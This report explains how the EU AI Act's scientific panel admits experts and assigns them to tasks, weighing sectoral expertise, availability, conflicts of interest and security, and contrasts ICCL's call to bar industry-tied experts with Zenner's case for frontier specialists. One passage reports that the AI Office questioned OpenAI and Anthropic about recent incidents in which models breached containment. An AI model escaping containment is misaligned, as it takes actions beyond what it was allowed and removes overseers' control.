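# How experts are chosen for the EU AI Act's scientific panel: sectoral expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and security

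## The panel and the two stages at which its experts are chosen

The scientific panel of independent experts consists of 60 specialists who advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, on enforcing the AI Act. The Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in steps. Most of the panel's work concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The panel advises on how to test these models and which of them need stricter rules, and it can send the Commission a formal warning about a particular model.

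The Commission chooses these experts in two stages. On 1 June 2026 it admitted 60 people to the panel. For each task, it then picks a small team of members, normally three. An expert on engineered viruses might serve the full two-year term and work only on tasks that involve biology. The criteria for admission to the panel and for assignment to a task only partly overlap, and the official texts are inconsistent about who makes the assignments.

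### What the panel does

The panel mainly serves the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Article 68*, reproduced on the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the panel's tasks. Members help to develop methods and benchmarks for measuring what a model can do, advise on how to classify models, and contribute to tools and templates. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police AI systems, can also ask members for support, including in cross-border investigations. Members also help with the Union safeguard procedure, in which the Commission reviews a disputed national measure against an AI system.

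According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk, and the law presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also classify a model this way by decision, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users. The provider, the company or other body that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name, must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts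 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The number of operations is only a rough measure of a model's capacity to cause any of these, so classification by decision leaves much to expert judgement.

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal and reasoned warning to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the "Implementing Regulation", sets out the detailed rules for the panel and requires at least a simple majority of its members, 31 of 60, to support an alert. Within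 two weeks of the alert being complete, the AI Office must decide whether to close it or take one of the steps open to it under the Act, such as demanding information or evaluating the model. The alert does not by itself oblige the provider to do anything.

The panel can also seek information that only the provider holds. The lead member on a task, the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from a provider. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, at least a third of the members, 20 of 60, must first authorise the rapporteur to make the request. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot go ahead without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and must give reasons if it refuses. Only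 the rapporteur and the contributors, the members who support the rapporteur on that task, may see the documents.

Under these rules, the choice of a rapporteur matters more than the title suggests. With a team of three, 57 of the 60 members may have to vote on an alert without having seen the provider's documents behind it, relying on their three colleagues' assessment. Any members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but the power to request information belongs to a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat. The Secretariat, which runs the panel's business, consists of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Going by the wording, members who start an alert themselves seem to need an appointment from the Commission's side before they can request a provider's documents.

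National authorities also request the panel's help through the AI Office. Article 69 of the Act (Springlex, *Article 69 Access to the pool of experts by the Member States*, 2024) lets member states call on the experts for their own enforcement work. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, a market surveillance authority must state what help it wants and why it needs the panel. The AI Office considers the request, again within two weeks, taking into account the panel's capacity and fair access for all member states. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

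### From the Act to a working panel

The European Commission appointed the panel twenty-two months after the Act entered into force. It published a draft of the Implementing Regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. It adopted the final text on 7 March 2025. Applications opened on 16 June 2025 with the Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and closed on 14 September. The Commission announced its selection eight and a half months later in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

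The new members had two months before enforcement began. Providers of general-purpose models had been under obligations since 2025. However, the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, a 2026 client notice from the law firm WSGR). The panel's power to send alerts took effect on the same day (*Article 90*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

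The panel held its first meeting shortly before that date. It met again in a special session on 9 October 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel lists the agenda: loss-of-control incidents involving models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Between the two meetings, the European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It changed the fees that member states may have to pay for the experts' help but did not change the rules for choosing the experts.

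### How the panel differs from the Advisory Forum

The Commission appointed an Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel, and readers of the news coverage could easily confuse the two. The Commission selected the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications across civil society, academia and industry. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three European standards bodies. The Forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards and practical difficulties in applying it.

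Forum members represent stakeholders. *Article 67*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, small firms and others. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and they may not send a colleague in their place or take instructions from anyone. An AI company can be represented in the Forum, but its employees cannot sit on the panel.

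The Forum also matters for sectoral expertise, meaning knowledge of a field in which AI is used or does harm, such as health or public security. In its June 2026 press release, the European Commission said the Forum's members included specialists in the different sectors that the Act covers. It described the panel in more technical terms, listing frontier AI (the most advanced models), engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. The Commission may therefore have meant to get its sector knowledge from the Forum and its model knowledge from the panel. That division works for general advice but less well for a specific investigation, because the Forum has no power to send alerts, and a hospital physician who sits on it cannot read a provider's confidential test results as a rapporteur on the panel could.

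### Admission to the panel

The Act requires panel members to have expertise in AI, to be independent of any provider, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Article 3 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation repeats these conditions, adds impartiality, and broadens what counts as expertise. Expertise may be scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" (concerned with how a technology and its social setting affect each other), and may relate to the impacts of AI or to anything else that helps to enforce the Act. It also includes, "as appropriate", knowledge of applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality.

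Independence means that a member may not, at any time during the term, work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect the member's judgement. Applicants had to submit a declaration of interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints. The Commission also had to follow rules on nationality and gender when it drew up the final list.

The detailed criteria are in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), and here the door narrows again. An applicant needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, professional experience, and a proven scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. The applicant also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

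- evaluating the capabilities, tendencies and impacts of general-purpose models;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical measures that reduce risk, such as safety training, filters and watermarks;
- risks from misuse and deployment, including weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, discrimination and harm to public health;
- the use of models for cyberattacks;
- the provider's own security, including the theft of a model;
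- risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour, such as deception or self-replication;
- the measurement of computing power.

All eight areas concern general-purpose models or the risks they raise. The call's general description of the expertise it seeks follows Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation almost word for word, but omits the phrase about applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. The examples under the eight areas restore some of this missing material by mentioning fundamental rights and public health. A virologist or a discrimination lawyer with an interest in large models could therefore apply with a fair chance of being chosen. None of the eight areas clearly fits someone who has spent a career on, say, the safety of AI in medical devices and has never worked on general-purpose models.

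The narrowing has lasting effects. Under Article 3, the Commission appoints experts based on the criteria in the call and can later assign tasks only to those it has appointed, so any expertise missing at appointment is also missing when tasks are assigned. The Commission had a sensible reason for the focus, which it stated in the call. The rules on general-purpose models were about to apply, and the AI Office needed help with those first. But the panel's tasks also include supporting national authorities, whose cases may concern an AI system in a school or a hospital.

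Members serve for two years, and the Commission may renew their appointment. Applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat go on a reserve list, which stays valid for the same period. If a member resigns or no longer meets the conditions of independence or confidentiality, the Commission can fill the seat from this list or, where necessary, through a new call. When replacing members, it aims to preserve the mix of expertise, countries and genders.

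The reserve list can supply missing expertise only when a seat on the panel falls vacant. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, when an assigned expert can no longer do the work, the Commission must replace that person with another panel member. It cannot bring in someone from the reserve list for a single task. It also cannot add a member, because it has already filled all 60 places the law allows. If at least three panel members agree, they can ask for a thematic hearing, where an outside specialist gives evidence without joining the team.

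### Assignment to a task

At the second stage, the Commission selects experts for a single piece of work rather than for the whole panel. The criteria no longer include nationality and gender, but they now include availability and security concerns. Instead of independence from providers, which is a condition of membership, the Commission considers "possible" conflicts of interest, a looser notion that can include ties that did not keep the expert off the panel. The call defines a conflict as any interest that may compromise an expert's ability to advise independently and in the public interest, or that others could reasonably perceive as doing so.

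The fullest statement of the criteria is in recital 6 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that set out the reasons for it.) Under the recital, those who appoint a team should take into account "expertise, including sectoral expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns". The list is open-ended because it follows the words "inter alia" ("among other things"). The binding rule is Article 7(1), which is similar but not identical to the recital, and several other provisions also concern this choice.

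| Text | Who appoints | Criteria | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 6 | The Chair and the Secretariat | Expertise, including sectoral expertise; availability; possible conflicts of interest; security concerns | A rapporteur and "relevant contributors" |
| Article 7(1) and (2) | The Commission, after consulting the Chair | Expertise; availability; other factors relevant to efficient performance, including possible conflicts of interest and security concerns | Optionally, a rapporteur and two contributors |
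| Article 14(4), on requests from national authorities | The Commission | Those of Article 7 | A rapporteur and two contributors |
| Article 15(2), on requests for information | The Secretariat | None stated | A rapporteur |
| Article 19(4), on measures after an alert | The Secretariat, after consulting the Chair | None stated | A rapporteur and two contributors |
| Section 5.5 of the call | The Secretariat, after consulting the Chair | Expertise; availability; other factors relevant to efficient performance | Optionally, a rapporteur and one or more contributors |

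The word "sectoral" appears only in recital 6, while Article 7(1) and the call use just "expertise". Someone could therefore cite the recital to argue for a physician on every task about health, or the article to argue for a team of the three best model evaluators.

The recital also puts conflicts of interest and security on the same level as expertise and availability, whereas Article 7(1) gives them as examples of "other factors" that bear on the efficient performance of the task. This is an odd way to describe a conflict of interest, since an expert with a conflict may still work efficiently. The wording suggests that the drafters wanted a possible conflict to be considered when putting a team together, and did not intend it to exclude an expert automatically.

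The Implementing Regulation is stricter in one case. The Commission may ask a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, which is separate from the panel's own tasks. If it concludes that this work could harm the member's ability to carry out a current panel task independently and impartially, it must reassign that task to someone else. The Act also places a general duty on the AI Office to have systems to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts. Managing a conflict and preventing one can lead to different decisions about the same expert, and the Act does not specify which takes priority.

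The texts are least consistent on who chooses the experts. Article 7(1) gives the choice to the Commission and the recital gives it to the Chair and the Secretariat together, while Articles 15(2) and 19(4) refer to the Secretariat. It looks as if somebody changed the drafting late and did not carry the change through, though that is a guess. The difference between "Commission" and "Secretariat" matters little in practice, because both halves of the Secretariat are Commission departments. The difference matters more for the Chair, who can block a name when appointing jointly with the Secretariat but can be overruled when the Commission only consults them.

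That difference could matter in a dispute. Part of the panel's job is to tell the AI Office things it may not want to hear, for example that it has overlooked a dangerous model. If the Office and its parent institution, the European Commission, decide who works on which question, they have some influence over the answer. The Chair is the natural counterweight, because the members nominate one of their own by simple majority before the Commission makes the appointment. According to the Commission, they have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as Chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members also have some say in their assignments, since the Commission must consult them before assigning them to a task and they may volunteer.

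### What a recital can do

The importance of the mismatch depends on the legal force of recitals. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the Act, recitals have no binding force by themselves, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. A recital can therefore help settle what an unclear article means, but it cannot replace a clear one.

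Article 7(1) clearly leaves the appointment decision to the Commission and gives the Chair a right to be consulted, so the recital cannot make it a joint decision.

Sectoral expertise is less simple because the two texts do not conflict on it. "Expertise" is a broad word, and the recital is good evidence that the drafters meant it to include knowledge of a sector. The recital makes such knowledge a proper consideration, but not a requirement. The Commission would have trouble arguing that sectoral knowledge is irrelevant to an assignment, but a critic would have about as much trouble showing that the Commission broke the law by adding a third model evaluator to a team instead of a physician.

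Section 5.5 of the call carries less weight than either. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation gives the call's criteria a legal role in admitting experts to the panel, but no comparable role in assigning them to tasks. The Commission must therefore still consider conflicts of interest and security under Article 7(1), even though section 5.5 omits them. The omission was probably loose drafting, since other parts of the call cover how conflicts are managed and classified information is protected. Still, an applicant who read only the section on tasks would not have learned that a conflict or a security concern could keep a member off a task.

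None of these texts ranks or weights the four criteria. Suppose the AI Office wants advice on whether a new model makes cyberattacks much easier. The member who knows the subject best works for an institute that takes money from AI companies. Another has no such ties and knows the subject fairly well, but is not free for two months. A third is free now and knows how hospitals and power grids fail under attack, but has never tested a model. The Commission must consider all of these facts under Article 7(1), and it could defend almost any choice among the three. The panel's members adopt its rules of procedure by simple majority, on a proposal from the Secretariat and with its agreement. Those rules could set an order of priority, but the Implementing Regulation does not require them to.

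There are three main views on how to fill this gap. One is that the Commission should exclude experts with ties to the AI industry, even if the panel loses some knowledge as a result. Another is that expertise in the most advanced models should come first, and that conflicts of interest should be disclosed and managed. The third is that breadth should come first, so that the panel includes people who understand the sectors, rights and societies that AI affects as well as people who understand the models.

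## The case for excluding experts with industry ties

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, wants the Commission to keep every expert with a conflict of interest off the panel. Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan made the case for ICCL in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a letter sent to the Commission on 24 September 2024, just over three weeks before it published its draft rules. ICCL later submitted detailed comments on the draft, but the Commission then became less strict about conflicts of interest.

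### ICCL's argument

The letter begins with the panel's influence on enforcement, including its members' possible access to providers' documents. ICCL also points out that, to qualify under the AI Act, experts must themselves demonstrate their independence from every provider.

ICCL argues that AI companies have spent heavily for years on think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. It cites a 2021 paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla that compares Big Tech with the tobacco industry as a threat to academic integrity, and a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article about Google paying professors. It also quotes Jonathan Kanter, then a US Assistant Attorney General, who said conflicts had become so common in a range of fields that "it is increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". According to ICCL, Tommaso Valletti, a former chief economist at the Commission,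 made the same point in the same month as Kanter.

ICCL says in its letter that the Commission cannot "actively manage" the panel's conflicts if industry money has spread this widely. It instead adopts the view of David Michaels, who used to run the US workplace safety agency, that "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

ICCL also predicts that providers will successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, as happened in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024. A court could then overturn a sound decision because of who helped prepare it.

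The Commission and the member states already fund the best academics in their fields, so ICCL expects no difficulty in finding enough impartial experts under a strict rule. In the "unlikely case" of a shortage, the letter suggests considering conflicted experts for the Advisory Forum instead.

The Commission's later rules on tasks strengthen the argument about influence. One biased member among 60 has little weight in a vote, but would have far more influence as rapporteur, since most of the panel must rely on the team's account of a provider's documents. Excessive leniency would also be hard to detect, because if a rapporteur never proposes a warning, there is nothing to review.

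### The draft, the responses and the final text

The October 2024 draft contained much of what ICCL wanted. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes the two main provisions. Article 10(2) said experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider, and Article 3(3) listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria. ICCL praised the emphasis on conflicts and asked for two changes to tighten the rule.

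ICCL wanted Article 10(3), which requires applicants to declare their interests, to state that a declared conflict makes the applicant ineligible. It also wanted to change recital 6, which includes "possible conflicts of interest" in the criteria for assigning experts to tasks. ICCL argued that the recital undermined Article 3, because if the Commission admits only people without conflicts, there will be none to consider later.

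The argument about the recital assumes that a person's conflicts are fixed, but they can change over time and from task to task. A member may join the panel with no conflict and acquire one when a spouse takes a job at an AI company. A patent may create a conflict for a task on watermarking but for none of the panel's other work. Even a panel that had met ICCL's standard when it was appointed would need a new check for each task.

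ICCL would exclude experts with "conflicts", but neither the letter nor the submission lists the ties that should disqualify an expert. ICCL does not say how many years must pass after a job at a provider, or how large a grant or shareholding must be to count, so someone still has to decide what a conflict is.

ICCL also asked that the AI Office be given a deadline to answer the panel's requests and that it publish its decisions with reasons. It wanted the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets so the panel could get the information it needed. These requests fit well with a strict rule on conflicts, since it is easier to justify giving confidential documents to experts with no ties to the provider's competitors. The final text included deadlines but kept the protection of trade secrets.

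Four other organisations that responded to the consultation did not ask for a bar:

- Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed publishing all declarations of interest within two weeks so that outsiders could verify the experts' independence. It also wanted enough technical depth on the panel to evaluate advanced models.
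- ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), from a society of computing professionals, suggested adding skills such as ethics, law and behavioural science, and did not discuss conflicts.
- The actuaries' association AAE (2024) supported the draft's broad view of expertise and likewise left conflicts aside.
- ACT | The App Association's *Consultation on implementing regulation establishing a scientific panel of independent experts* (2024) wanted the panel to include representatives of different levels of industry, especially small firms. This is close to the opposite of ICCL's request, because some small developers would themselves count as providers of AI systems.

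The European Commission adopted a looser rule in March 2025. Its final text no longer lists "absence of conflict of interest" as a selection criterion, and it replaces the ban on "financial or other interests" with a narrower rule about employment by providers and contracts with them during the term. The Commission did not add ICCL's ineligibility clause, and recital 6 still refers to "possible conflicts of interest". ICCL had found an inconsistency between the strict criterion and the recital, which the Commission removed by dropping the criterion.

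Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, listed conflict of interest among the sensitive matters on which the text had changed significantly. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) described a move from a blanket prohibition to a focused requirement that experts be independent of providers. It noted that the final text does not expressly treat work for think tanks as compromising an expert's judgement. Think tanks were one of the two channels of influence ICCL had named in its letter.

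### Similar complaints about other EU advisers

Transparency groups and members of the European Parliament have raised related concerns about other parts of EU policy. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that Big Tech had weakened the code of practice for general-purpose models. That complaint concerned companies' access to the drafting process, and Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission denied they had more access than others. The same article cited a 2020 case in which the EU Ombudsman warned about giving policy contracts to consultancies with a vested interest in the market on which they advise. The warning is closer to ICCL's point, although it concerned firms rather than individual scientists.

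A case from October 2025 resembles ICCL's worry about indirect funding. In *Conflict of interest of the European Digital Media Observatory*, Green MEP Geese (2025) asked the Commission about an EU-funded body whose representatives had advised its officials. She pointed out that the observatory also has a major role in running a media fund that received €25 million from Google. The question of a conflict arises even if no one at the observatory works for Google.

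In June 2026, 41 MEPs led by the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei questioned the choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as an adviser on industrial AI. According to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026), they wanted to see his declaration of interests and the Commission's full assessment of conflicts, and to know what safeguards and recusals would apply. Recusal means stepping aside from a particular matter, so it only makes sense for an adviser who keeps the post despite a conflict. Although the MEPs were hostile to the appointment, they were partly asking for the kind of conflict management that ICCL rejects.

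### Bias and the appearance of bias

ICCL's point about funding is that industry money makes experts' advice worse. Its point about the courts applies even if the advice is fair, because a court may object to a panel that appears biased.

Funding could distort advice in several ways. A grant might make a researcher more lenient toward the company that paid for it. Or a company might fund people who already agree with it, and the staff and computers it pays for would help them publish papers that strengthen their claim to a seat on the panel. Barring experts with industry ties would reduce the company's influence in both cases, though in the second it would exclude people for views that are honestly their own. It would help much less if funding mainly affects which questions a whole field studies, because researchers without industry grants read the same journals and use the same benchmarks.

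The letter does not show how large any of these effects is among AI researchers. Michaels drew his conclusion from industries' efforts to cast doubt on health research, and Kanter was speaking at a conference on competition law. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they do not establish that an AI researcher with a company grant would misjudge a dangerous model, or that a rule against working on tasks about that company would not be enough.

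The legal argument is easier to defend because it does not require proof of bias, but it applies to different cases. A provider has little reason to sue over lenient treatment by an expert it funds, but much more reason to sue if an expert who advised action against it has links to a rival. A grant from one AI company could therefore create a risk of leniency when the expert works on a task about that company and a risk of litigation when the task is about its competitor.

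In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe commented on separate draft rules for experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. It complained that providers could not formally object to an expert, and said a provider might know of "potential ties to competitors or past litigation". This supports ICCL's prediction that providers will look for weaknesses in experts' impartiality.

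But excluding people with industry ties would satisfy only part of CCIA Europe's complaint. An academic with no industry funding might still face an objection for having once taken part in a lawsuit against a technology company. CCIA Europe also questioned whether panel members should serve as evaluators, and wanted evaluators to be independent of the Commission. ICCL would recruit academics funded by the Commission and member states, and a determined provider could call that funding a tie too. Excluding people with industry ties would remove some grounds for a challenge, probably the most damaging ones, but the panel could still face litigation. ICCL predicts that such challenges will succeed, but the 2024 ruling shows only that they can.

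### Which ties would count

The effect of excluding experts with industry ties depends heavily on what counts as a tie. The declaration form in the European Commission's call for applicants covers far more than jobs at AI companies. It asks about employment, consultancy and unpaid posts over the past five years, and about support for the applicant's research or for "the research entity to which you belong". It also covers shareholdings, patents, public positions and the interests of close family members. The form does not mention cloud credits, which give researchers free use of a company's computers, but it asks about "non-monetary support".

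The table compares the draft's ban on interests "in a provider" with the final rule and the form. The draft's wording is brief, so the entries for it are interpretations.

| Tie | Draft | Final rule | Declaration form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a provider during the term | Bars it | Bars it | Asks |
| Job at a provider that ended two years earlier | Unclear, if the expert kept no shares | Does not bar it | Asks about the past five years |
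| Shares in a provider | Bars them | Does not bar them automatically | Asks above a set value, or at 5 percent of votes |
| Provider's grant to the expert's own project | Probably bars it | Depends on the contract | Asks |
| Provider's grant to the expert's university | Unclear | Does not bar it automatically | Asks about the "research entity" |
| Cloud credits for the expert's own project | Probably bars them | Depends on the contract | Covers them as non-monetary support |
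| Job at a think tank that a provider funds | Unclear | Does not bar it automatically | Asks, if the think tank has an interest in the field |

ICCL's reasoning seems to extend to the whole table, because ICCL names universities and think tanks as the routes by which companies gain influence. Its proposed amendment is less definite, because it would exclude people with "conflicts" in their declarations, and under the form's guidance a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. If the Commission had added ICCL's clause but left that guidance unchanged, it could still have admitted almost anyone by finding that a particular interest did not amount to a conflict.

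Treating every "yes" on the form as a conflict of interest would produce odd results. For example, it would give Shrishak and Ryan a conflict, because they would have to answer yes when asked whether they have held a position that involved defending an opinion in the panel's field. A workable exclusion rule needs its own list of disqualifying ties, and ICCL did not supply one.

Some ties are more indirect than any in the table. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. A rule about interests in a provider would miss such a tie unless the Commission also examined donors' investments.

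A graded test is an alternative to excluding experts outright. The AI Office is developing one for external evaluators, the organisations outside a provider that test its models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an October 2026 report on a workshop held that July, describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including financial independence. Scoring would let the Commission treat a small award of computing time as less serious than a large shareholding. It would also give the Commission more discretion, and ICCL argues in part that the Commission should not be trusted with that discretion.

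### How many experts a bar would remove

In its letter, ICCL quotes Kanter on how rare neutral academics have become, then says in the next paragraph that the Commission will easily find enough of them. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true, since neutral experts might be a small share of the field and still number more than 60. But a bar on industry ties excludes more people the more widespread industry funding is, and the letter gives no figure for how many AI researchers receive it.

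*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* found that at least nine academics and civil society representatives on an earlier EU advisory group worked at institutions with funding ties to Big Tech, including the Technical University of Munich. These ties were often worth millions of euros. The count relies on publicly available information, so the true number may be higher. It is also based on funding to institutions, not individuals, so it doesn't show how many of the nine received any of the money themselves.

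That distinction matters a great deal for the scientific panel because most of its members work in academia, according to the European Commission. A bar based on personal income would affect people who had consulted for or worked at a provider, while one based on grants to a university would exclude everyone at the Munich university, including a lawyer or physician who had never dealt with a technology company.

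A bar on experts with industry ties could leave enough people to fill the panel's 60 seats but too few in some specialties. Suppose that 300 people met the call's other criteria. Removing half of them would leave 150, and removing 80 percent would still leave 60. But if only 12 of the 300 specialized in how models help with cyberattacks, removing 80 percent of those specialists would leave two or three, barely enough for one team, and one of them might be unavailable.

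The nationality rules make the problem worse. The Commission must appoint between one and three experts from each member state that has qualified applicants. If half of all qualified applicants, at random, had a disqualifying tie, a country with one qualified applicant would have a one in two chance of losing its seat, and a country with three would have a one in eight chance. The Commission also could not replace a rare specialist with a fourth expert from a country that already had three on the panel. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee has warned that the limit of three could shut out expertise available only in certain regions.

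Research on the most advanced models needs large amounts of computing power and often access that only a provider can give, so experts with recent practical experience of these models probably have more industry ties than average. ICCL's confidence that there are enough experts without ties is plausible for the panel as a whole, but much less so for the specialities in which the AI Office most needs help.

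The case for exclusion is therefore stronger for some ties than others. A shareholding gives an expert a personal stake, and the expert can often sell the shares before joining. Recent consultancy income is also personal and easy to identify. Barring experts with these ties would probably exclude few people. Barring everyone whose university has accepted industry money would rule out far more, and the evidence that such money affects an individual's advice is weaker.

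## The case for putting frontier expertise first and managing conflicts

Zenner (2025) argued in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the Commission should look first for people with hands-on knowledge of the most advanced models, and should accept that many of them have had dealings with AI companies. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and worked on the technical side of the AI Act negotiations, but he wrote the article in a personal capacity. It appeared on 31 October 2025, after applications had closed and while the Commission was still choosing members.

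### Why specialists should come first

Zenner says that many earlier European expert groups consisted only of AI generalists. He thinks their results were mixed, because the members were often close to public policy debates but far from technical developments. He does not name the groups, so this is hard to check. For the panel, he wants researchers who follow the newest models closely and question what companies say about them. He particularly wants independent evaluators who have uncovered models' capabilities and risks from outside the companies that built them. Some of these people would come from think tanks, which ICCL regards as a channel of industry influence.

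Zenner also wants members in their twenties and thirties who will do the work themselves. His example is the code of practice for general-purpose models. He credits much of its adoption to the vice-chairs who helped draft it, because they had practical experience and worked very long hours. Neither the Implementing Regulation nor the call mentions age, and the call's requirement of proven scientific impact probably favours people with longer careers. Age is a rough guide in any case, because an older expert who tests models every week would suit Zenner's purpose better than a younger one who no longer does.

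A panel without this kind of knowledge would also depend on the companies to tell it what mattered, which is a form of industry influence that no declaration of interests would reveal. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) reports that members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices. A company can answer a vague question truthfully and reveal very little. Someone who has run similar tests knows to ask what network access the model had, which records the company kept and how long the breach went unnoticed.

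Another argument for tolerating some ties is that they are easier to work around than a lack of expertise. A grant from one company matters most on tasks about that company or its rivals, so the Commission can give those tasks to someone else. Not understanding how evaluators test models weakens an expert's work on nearly every task.

Few others have made the whole case in public. The Future of Life Institute supported part of it in its comments on the draft rules, saying that advanced expertise on AI risks was scarce worldwide and that the panel should have room for specialists from outside Europe. Unlike Zenner, it also wanted at least one national from each country. A post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, welcomed the panel as a source of "real technical expertise", but said that members could have no financial interest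 in a provider. The actual rule is less strict, and the post's support for the panel may have rested partly on this mistake.

The AI Act gives this view some support. Article 68, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "up-to-date" scientific or technical expertise in AI. The Act also imposes a duty to manage conflicts of interest, which suggests that its drafters did not share ICCL's belief that such conflicts cannot be managed.

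### Which industry contacts the rules allow

Zenner gives three examples of contacts that the best experts often have: research grants, policy work and contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The rules treat these differently. The Implementing Regulation bans contracts with providers only if the contracts could affect a member's independence, but the European Commission's call bans all contracts with providers from the moment of application. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The Commission can hardly have meant that, but red teamers with current contracts in their own names would clearly have had to end them before applying.

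The rules therefore allow past contacts much more readily than present ones. The panel loses some expertise as a result, because knowledge of the newest models goes out of date quickly and the people who have it are likely to have recent contacts too. The wording is also less clear about an expert whose employer holds the contract.

Some contact between evaluators and companies follows from the AI Act itself. The European Commission's workshop report on external evaluators calls their involvement a key element in assessing and reducing the risks of the most capable models. It says they should know the relevant domain, be skilled in evaluation, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. But evaluators often depend on the provider for access. If the Commission treated every such arrangement as disqualifying, it would be encouraging a profession while barring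 its members from the panel.

### What applicants must declare

Zenner's approach works only if the European Commission knows about experts' ties and acts on them. The Commission learns of these ties mainly through the declaration form in the first annex to its call. Applicants must answer eight groups of questions and give details whenever they answer yes.

| Subject | What the applicant must declare | Period |
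|---|---|---|
| Work | Jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation for organisations with an interest in the panel's field | Past five years |
| Management and advisory boards | A part in such an organisation's internal decisions, or work on its scientific advisory body with a vote on the results | Past five years |
| Research support | Grants, fellowships, sponsorship, rents and non-monetary support, to the applicant or the applicant's research entity | Past five years |
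| Investments | Holdings of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5 percent of its votes | Current |
| Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
| Public positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in regulatory, legislative or court proceedings; posts that involved representing interests or defending an opinion in the field | Past five years |
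| Close family | Interests of a spouse or registered partner, children and parents that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence | None stated |
| Other | Anything else that could seem to undermine it | None stated |

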